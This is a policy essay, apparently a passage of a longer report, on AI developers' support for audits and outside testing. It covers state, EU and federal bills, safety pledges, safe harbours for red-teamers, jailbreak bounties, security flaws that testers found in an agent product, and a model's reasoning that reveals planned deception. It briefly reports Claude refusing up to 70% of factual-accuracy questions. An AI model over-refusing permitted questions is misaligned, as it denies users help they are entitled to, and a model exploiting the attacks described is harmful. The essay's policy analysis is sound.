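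The changes Anthropic asked the committee to make would have kept the audit but given the auditor less to check, because the law would no longer have required a good plan. In exchange, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, so protection from lawsuits was probably not its main aim.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its remaining concerns included the audit. A state agency could impose binding requirements on auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", but the developer could ignore their recommendations. Anthropic thought this might produce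 good standards and a competent auditing profession, or audits that missed the main dangers.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was opposing an audit requirement that could soon have become law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

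### State laws without a general audit

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. That July, an analysis by the California Assembly (2025) described amendments that would require annual third-party audits. The amendments followed advice from experts whom Newsom had convened. The legislature later removed the requirement, and the law it passed relies on disclosure. It is unclear who asked for the removal, but industry pressure is a plausible explanation because technology companies had fought similar clauses elsewhere.

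Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after the audit clause had been removed. It praised the bill for applying an expert group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". The Assembly's analysts had proposed audits to carry out the same group's advice. Without them, the public had to rely much more on what companies reported about themselves. Anthropic's endorsement shows that it would accept a binding state law, but not whether it would accept an audit.

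An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* lists the act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that Anthropic supported, and says the company's approach at the time was to back disclosure.

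California also passed rules for the auditors. AB 1405 requires them to enrol with the state from January 2027 before they carry out any audit required by another state law, according to a California Senate analysis. This may make audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't require any developer to have one. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified companies would have had some protection from lawsuits, but legislators later dropped that provision. A California Assembly analysis, apparently of a later version, describes standards that a state agency would publish for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 and SB 813 appear to be the two bills on assessors and auditors that OpenAI belatedly endorsed in September 2026.

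*Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion in property damage if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company could qualify for this protection without an outside audit. OpenAI argued that such rules would reduce the risk of serious harm and help avoid a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic opposed the bill. Publishing a report is a weak condition for so much protection, because the company writes the report itself and, unless it was reckless, would not have to pay for harm the report missed.

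### The European duty that Meta refused

The European Union went further than these states. Developers can use its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow the code's safety chapter have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose the largest risks. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

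Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures show that several developers would accept outside testing as a regular duty when the alternative was to prove compliance with the Act another way. The exceptions could weaken that duty, because with so few evaluators available, a developer might find it easy to report that it had looked for one and failed.

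### Federal audits in exchange for state powers

In Congress, proposals for audits came with preemption, in which federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months by licensed independent auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, from the opinion newsletter lockestep1776, counts 203 state legislators from 42 states, including 98 Republicans, who signed a letter against it.

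Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, which would require annual audits of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether that framework was good enough, according to amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The chemical industry's certificates lacked this second check.

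The same newsletter, citing the *Washington Examiner*, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing the bill's regulatory provisions by mid-September. This is much better evidence of OpenAI's position than its general calls for audits, because the bill had specific wording and would have bound OpenAI. But the bill would also have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. OpenAI's June proposal had also been milder than Anthropic's, because under OpenAI's a bad evaluation could not block a model, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out.

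Anthropic also wrote its own bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its models, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Only the Commerce Department could then act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The risk would have to be that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

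Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so the dispute was partly about whether its draft counted as a strong law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it was under existing law.

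*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a more mixed verdict from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also saw an innocent reason for these limits, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse those powers. In June, the government had made Anthropic suspend its best models for nearly three weeks.

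Fear of abuse is a good reason to let a judge review a shutdown quickly, but a weaker reason to allow action only against an imminent risk of disaster. Anthropic had asked for a similar limit in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, so the condition was not simply a response to the shutdown. Its position on this seems to have changed less between 2024 and the draft than Amodei's speeches and essays suggest.

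Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days, and thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law, and that courts could halt both the internal use and the release of a model. The draft also left state liability law and the government's export controls in place. He promised to narrow the preemption clause, including by giving states a role in setting standards for evaluators, and said Anthropic was still considering how to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. thezvi replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept, and that Anthropic seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone.

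Critics had objected that the draft bill's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would burden smaller companies. But *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill also has a $500 million revenue test, which would exempt most startups.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei set out a stronger plan on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that a law should contain five things:

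- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.
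- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be government staff or work for licensed private organisations.
- **A speed limit.** Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and work on safety would probably have a narrow exemption.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds for what models can do, and block models that crossed them without the required safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

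He also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied with the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The table compares these principles with the two earlier texts.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
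|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators, whom developers can pay | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| What can stop a model | A federal emergency order against imminent catastrophic risk, with later review | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if the risk is imminent and very large | A government decision that the risk is unacceptable or the safeguards are inadequate |
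| State rules on audits | No new duties on developers | Overridden | Allowed to be stricter |
| Liability law | General law still applies | State common law still applies | Unchanged, and compliance is no defence |

Between the October draft and the essay, Democrats won both houses of Congress. thezvi suspected that Anthropic had been trying to pass preemption before they took control, which would resemble Philip Morris's strategy. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but Cimino had promised to revise the clause two weeks before the election, and Amodei had publicly opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025. Endorsing a floor had also become easier by the time Amodei did it. On 19 November, Trahan had announced that the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

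Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) finds the plan self-serving. It objects to auditors with ties to Anthropic and expects foreign models to lose access to the American market. It also argues that the rules would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese ones keep releasing cheap models that perform nearly as well. The last two complaints are inconsistent, because Anthropic would gain little from the plan if cheap Chinese models stayed on sale. But Amodei also wants to hold Chinese developers back. The National reports that he urged Congress to pass three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. The plan would also let the government send its own staff as auditors, which would remove the conflict of interest if the government could hire enough experts.

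Other critics find the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the plan would do nothing to prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically from today's level. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams quotes both criticisms and Representative Greg Casar's demand for a ban on AI too powerful to control. Amodei's fifth principle partly answers Westover and Sheffield, since a regulator could block a model without proving that it was about to cause harm. But the regulator would still need tests good enough to show when a model had crossed a threshold.

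Bullock agreed with many of the principles but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was the October draft, which left out most of those principles. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. thezvi worries that, with this arrangement, a company could write its legal risk assessments for the regulator and make its real decisions elsewhere.

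Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay was voluntary, and if so, it was a real sacrifice. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to research better ones, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. A company that feared losing its lead would wait longer only if its rivals had to, so the shorter wait doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. Whether he supports a specific bill with a 60-day wait would be a stronger test of his sincerity.

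### Three tests of support

The bills let readers compare what companies asked for with what they accepted. The table shows whether each company backed an audit or outside test that would bind it, whether it did so without preemption of state law, and whether it did so without a shield from liability. A dash means the company opposed the bill, so the last two criteria don't apply.

| Company and text | Backed an audit that binds itself? | Without preemption? | Without a liability shield? |
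|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes, with doubts | Yes | Yes |
| xAI's Musk on SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047, 2024 | No | – | – |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the EU code's safety chapter, 2025 | Yes, with exceptions | Not at issue | Yes |
| Anthropic on SB 53, September 2025 | No audit in the text | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI on Illinois's SB 3444, April 2026 | No audit needed for the shield | Yes | No |
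| OpenAI on the FRONTIER Act, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's own draft, October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, in most areas | Yes |

Among the American bills, only SB 1047 drew support that passed all three tests, and that support was limited. Anthropic stopped short of a full endorsement, and Musk gave his in a post on X. Musk's company later sued to block a Colorado law that required risk assessments, which suggests that his support did not extend to state AI regulation in general. Amodei's principles also pass the tests, but nobody had turned them into a bill by early December, so Anthropic had no specific provisions to contest.

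Before November, OpenAI and Anthropic backed federal audits only in proposals that also restricted state regulation. They may have wanted preemption and offered audits to get it, or they may have wanted audits and expected a Republican Congress to demand preemption in return. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't constrain regulation. Trahan's revised bill can help distinguish these explanations, because a company that wanted audits for their own sake should support it at least as strongly as the original.

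Google and Meta backed none of the American bills in the table. Google's position is hard to interpret because it did accept outside testing in Europe. Meta's position is more consistent. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, though by September 2026 it had promised outside checks in the White House Accord.

### Objections that deserve an answer

A company can support audits and still have good reasons to oppose an early mandate. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that AI safety was too new to have established best practices. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. A law that fixed the details might have locked the industry into poor methods. Specifying every test in advance would also have been hard for a model that takes months to train.

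This argument was reasonable at the time. In its August letter, Anthropic predicted that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, and Amodei asked for mandatory testing less than two years later. A company that was only stalling would have had little reason to say when its objection would stop applying. The argument was always weaker against audits of simple facts, such as whether a company had run the tests it promised.

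Companies also object to conflicting state rules. California requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in its letter on SB 1047, while New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours. lockestep1776 points out that a developer covered by both will meet the shorter deadline. This is inconvenient but possible. Audits could cause more trouble if two states licensed different auditors or required different criteria, since a company might then have to pay for two audits of the same model.

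*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example of a more serious conflict from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers's group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate is therefore little help in judging the cost of audits.

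At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to waiting for Congress because three years without new state rules "is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would give companies one standard without weakening the rules. States could also agree to accept each other's licensed auditors.

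A shortage of auditors might be the most practical objection to mandatory audits. The amuse newsletter warns that if only three organisations were qualified and each had a nine-month queue, a mandatory audit could keep a sound model off the market. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers, and it requires a federal watchdog to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers. But a company that raises this objection should also favour paying to train more auditors, or letting the government hire its own.

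### Campaign money and quieter influence

Companies and their executives also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

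Meta put $65 million into its own political effort, then took back $25 million before the November 2026 elections, according to a report that thezvi quotes. One commentator took this as a sign that the groups opposing regulation were spending far less than they had advertised. Meta may also have decided that the spending was no longer helping it much, since AI had become unpopular with voters.

This spending is weak evidence of developers' positions on audits in particular, because the groups supported or opposed candidates based on the candidates' views on AI as a whole. Brockman's donations were his own, so they don't establish OpenAI's position on any clause. But they make the company's calls for regulation less reassuring, since its president was helping to fund campaigns against a sponsor of such regulation. Anthropic's donation fits its public position better, though it could also have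 won goodwill among the lawmakers who would later consider Anthropic's draft.

Much of the industry's influence on policy is harder to trace than donations are. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture US regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss and which options they consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

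The study can suggest how companies might influence policy, but it can't measure their influence. Its 17 interviewees can't represent everyone in AI policy, and they described what they believed companies were doing, which they may not have seen firsthand. The number who mentioned a method also doesn't show how well it works. The interviews took place before Congress had the 2026 bills, so they can't explain what happened to those bills. The interviews do suggest that who writes the first draft may matter. Anthropic's bill never reached a vote, but for a few days in October, the debate in Washington over AI audits was largely about whether to accept it.

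## Outside testing before autumn 2026 and the reasons developers gave for limiting it

Developers made promises about testing to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, before Congress debated an audit bill. Researchers and campaigners later tried to find out whether the companies had kept these promises, mostly by reading what the companies had published about themselves.

### Scoring the promises

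*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the White House commitments, using only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria and Apple met four. The average was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testers had looked for every kind of risk named in the commitments. Half of the companies gave no evidence that they rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws. This is fairly strong evidence that they didn't, because a company that pays such rewards has every reason to advertise them.

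Silence about security is harder to interpret, because a company might guard its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, without disclosing how. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting theirs. The method could also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they had no models that made either. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of 480 answers, or about seven per company, before discussing them. Since a single answer separates OpenAI from Anthropic, their order means little.

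These scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had also left at least one part of their promise unmet. This test is strict because it fails a company that missed one detail as well as a company that did nothing.

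*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions, so part of the fall may be due to harder questions, but part of it came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores also depended on effort, since companies that wrote their own report for the index scored considerably higher. Anthropic didn't write one, but it still disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more.

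Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table gives the results for the five main American developers.

| Company | White House criteria met, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety index score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Safety index grade for risk assessment |
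|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | 2.66 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | −6 | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | 1.32 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | 2.28 | C+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored in 2024; 14 out of 100 in 2025 | 0.65 | D− |

The institute's grades are not quite neutral. It campaigns for limits on AI, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The institute also concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, whereas an audit would check them.

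### What outsiders got to test

The government institutes were slow to get access to models at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute some form of early access. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models, and the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed.

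Within a year, the institutes were finding faults that developers had missed. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

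In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. A rival is a skilled tester with no reason to flatter, but each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it. The results could not delay a launch because the models were already on sale.

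Reports of pre-launch testing were less encouraging. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testing periods to days, compared with the six months testers had for GPT-4. One of those testers said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. This is plausible for question-and-answer tests, but not for tests that require a person to think of new ways to attack the model.

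The Future of Life Institute compiled the arrangements for each developer's flagship model as of June 2026:

| Developer and model | Outside testers listed | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication of early results | When testing finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | The testers, after company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
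| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Google, which writes its own summary | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Scale AI | Not stated | Not stated | Before broad use inside the company |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and the British and American institutes, among others | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, whose approval testers need | After broad use inside the company |

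Meta listed the most outside testers and Anthropic the fewest, although Anthropic had argued for outside testing since 2024 and Meta had refused to sign the European code. One of Meta's testers was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a large stake in 2025. The number of testers is also a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. The British institute could read all of Claude's written reasoning and tested unreleased versions of the model, which may be more useful than several short contracts.

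The institute found no mention of an outsider checking any of the nine companies' own tests of dangerous capabilities. It looked at documents about one flagship model per company, so it could have missed reviews of other things, such as METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Still, outsiders mostly ran their own tests, and readers had to trust the companies' much larger sets of results.

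### Anthropic rewrites its policy

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety policy has less to check if the company weakens the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

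Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0 in February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In the new version, Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

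Kaplan's explanation fits the race game. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and for more than two years it got credit for a promise it would not keep when it mattered most. In its defence, it announced the change openly, and later in 2026 it postponed training its next model although no pledge required it to.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B−. The institute found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

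### Suspended accounts and the call for a safe harbour

All of these testers had the developer's permission. A researcher without permission who tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon usually breaks the terms of service, because the test requires asking for that help. The company may then suspend the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films.

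In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 100 people signed an open letter in support. A *legal* safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software. A *technical* safe harbour protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal typing the same request, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance.

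A safe harbour gives researchers no access beyond the public product, so it doesn't help them examine an unreleased model or a company's internal practices. It also binds only the company that grants it, not a prosecutor or a film studio. Someone still has to decide what counts as good faith, and if the company decides, the researchers who annoy it most have the least protection.

OpenAI widened its legal protection to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. Wan and colleagues now ask companies about their safe-harbour policy as part of the transparency index. Several developers also pay for reports of flaws, and the Future of Life Institute has compared their terms. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one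 that got past GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, provided they warn it first. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour and pays only for ordinary security bugs.

Some secrecy is justified because nobody should publish a way to get bioweapons advice from a model while it still works. But that reason lasts only until the company fixes the flaw. Google's security researchers generally give software makers 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details. A similar deadline would let AI developers protect the public without letting them hide flaws they had decided not to fix.

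### Trade secrets

A frontier developer's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and some of what a tester needs to see would help a competitor. For example, the text in which a model works through a problem can reveal that the model is planning to deceive someone, but another company could also use that text to train a cheaper imitation. Evaluators' staff may later take jobs at rival laboratories, and they would still know what they had learned even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

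This is a good reason to choose evaluators carefully and to remove real secrets from their reports. It doesn't justify keeping the conclusion secret, because an evaluator can write that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens without revealing how the company trained it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, IBM is the only company in the transparency index that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. IBM's models are not at the frontier, so it has less to lose than OpenAI would, but its example shows that a company can give auditors such data without being ruined.

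Illinois wrote a compromise into law with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, without redactions. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they can't easily tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hid a trade secret or something embarrassing. Giving a regulator the full text in confidence would solve that, but it would add another place from which the text could leak. The contracts of late 2026 also had to settle who could remove what.

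### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the company's safeguards. Each additional organisation that holds a copy makes theft more likely. If each of ten evaluators had a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the annual chance of at least one break-in would be nearly 10%.

However, very few tests require a copy of the model. Most evaluators only send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Those who want to examine its internal workings can use a *secured environment*, such as a locked-down machine at the developer's office that lets them run their tools on the weights but not take anything away. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to refuse access, though it is a strong reason to refuse copies. Citing that risk is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 decision to remove sophisticated insiders from the threats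 its security standard covers, because employees can reach the weights far more easily than visitors can.

In a secured environment, the developer can watch the evaluator work. A developer that has seen the test questions can train its next model to answer them well without making it any safer. Evaluators in biology may also have questions too dangerous to share. The European code therefore requires signatories to get evaluators' permission before storing or analysing what they type or what the model answers. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps no such records unless the evaluator agrees. OpenAI offers to delete them on request, but says this isn't always technically possible for unreleased models.

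Hardware could replace some of this trust with *mutual privacy*. Certain chips can keep a program and its data encrypted even from the owner of the machine. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and score it.
2. The chip issues a signed statement confirming that it is running exactly that program.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
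4. Only the score comes out.

This arrangement hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. It suits a fixed set of questions with automatic marking, but not an expert who needs to read each answer before deciding what to try next, because the answers may reveal secrets. The score applies only to the file that the developer loaded, so someone still has to confirm that customers get the same model. Evaluators also can't use any chip to check whether the staff responsible for reviewing blocked requests are doing so.

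### Findings that could end up in court

A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer that outside experts give warnings by phone rather than in writing, because a written warning is useful to anyone who later sues. OpenAI and Google already face claims that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves, and the family of one teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A dated report warning of the same problem would make such a case much easier to win.

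Whether a company should fear a written report depends on what it would do with the warning. Suppose an undetected flaw has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and victims would win in court half the time. The company can expect to pay $5 million. A report raises the victims' chance of winning to 90%. If the company then fixes the flaw well enough to cut the risk to 2%, its expected payment falls to $1.8 million. If it does nothing, its expected payment rises to $9 million. So a company that intends to fix what testers find should usually welcome a written report, even on financial grounds alone.

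Some flaws have no good fix, however. For example, nobody has yet found a complete defence against jailbreaks. A careful developer that commissions thorough tests could therefore end up with a longer list of known, unsolved problems than a careless one. Protecting every audited company from lawsuits would remove that disadvantage, but victims could no longer sue for compensation. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has taken a narrower approach, waiving most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A similar rule for AI would reduce the risk from regulators, but victims could still sue.

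### Delay and cost

Delay probably matters to developers much more than audit fees do. Suppose a new model would add 5% to the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion a year. A four-week delay would then cost $250 million, more than ten times the $20 million assumed earlier for a year's audit. Some customers would buy a month later, which lowers the figure, but a rival might launch in the meantime and keep them.

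Slow tests may also produce results too late to be useful. The most realistic way to measure how much a model helps with biology is to have volunteers attempt the work with and without it. One such trial, in a real laboratory, included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google still cited the trial when assessing the Gemini 3 generation. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial with volunteers on its current flagship model. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7.

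But outside tests can start before the company is otherwise ready to launch. OpenAI told the institute that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad use inside the company. Evaluators could start the day a model is ready for most of the staff. The drawback is that they would be testing an early version, and developers often keep adjusting a model until launch. Google adjusted Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, and described the changes. Evaluators could spend most of their time on the early version and the last few days checking whether the final one behaves differently.

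Early access can't remove the disadvantage of waiting when competitors don't. A developer acting in good faith might limit a test to two weeks for this reason alone. As in the race game, though, it should then support a law that makes everyone wait.

### Evaluators who might get it wrong

Developers can also point out that outsiders know less about the models than the people who built them. An evaluator may wrongly report that a model is harmless because they don't know how to get the best out of it, or raise a false alarm because they mistake impressive-sounding nonsense for a working protocol. Since there is no agreed way to measure many of these risks, a company could lose months of sales to a mistake and have nowhere to appeal.

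This is a good argument against giving a single evaluator the power to block a release. It doesn't do much to justify restricting what evaluators can see, because lack of access is one reason they make mistakes. It also doesn't support letting the company control publication, since the company can publish a reply. Developers already rely on these evaluators' findings when they are favorable. OpenAI cites SecureBio, Irregular and both government institutes in its GPT-5.5 documentation as part of its case that the model was safe to release. If developers trust the evaluators' work enough to use it this way, they should also allow unfavorable findings to be published.

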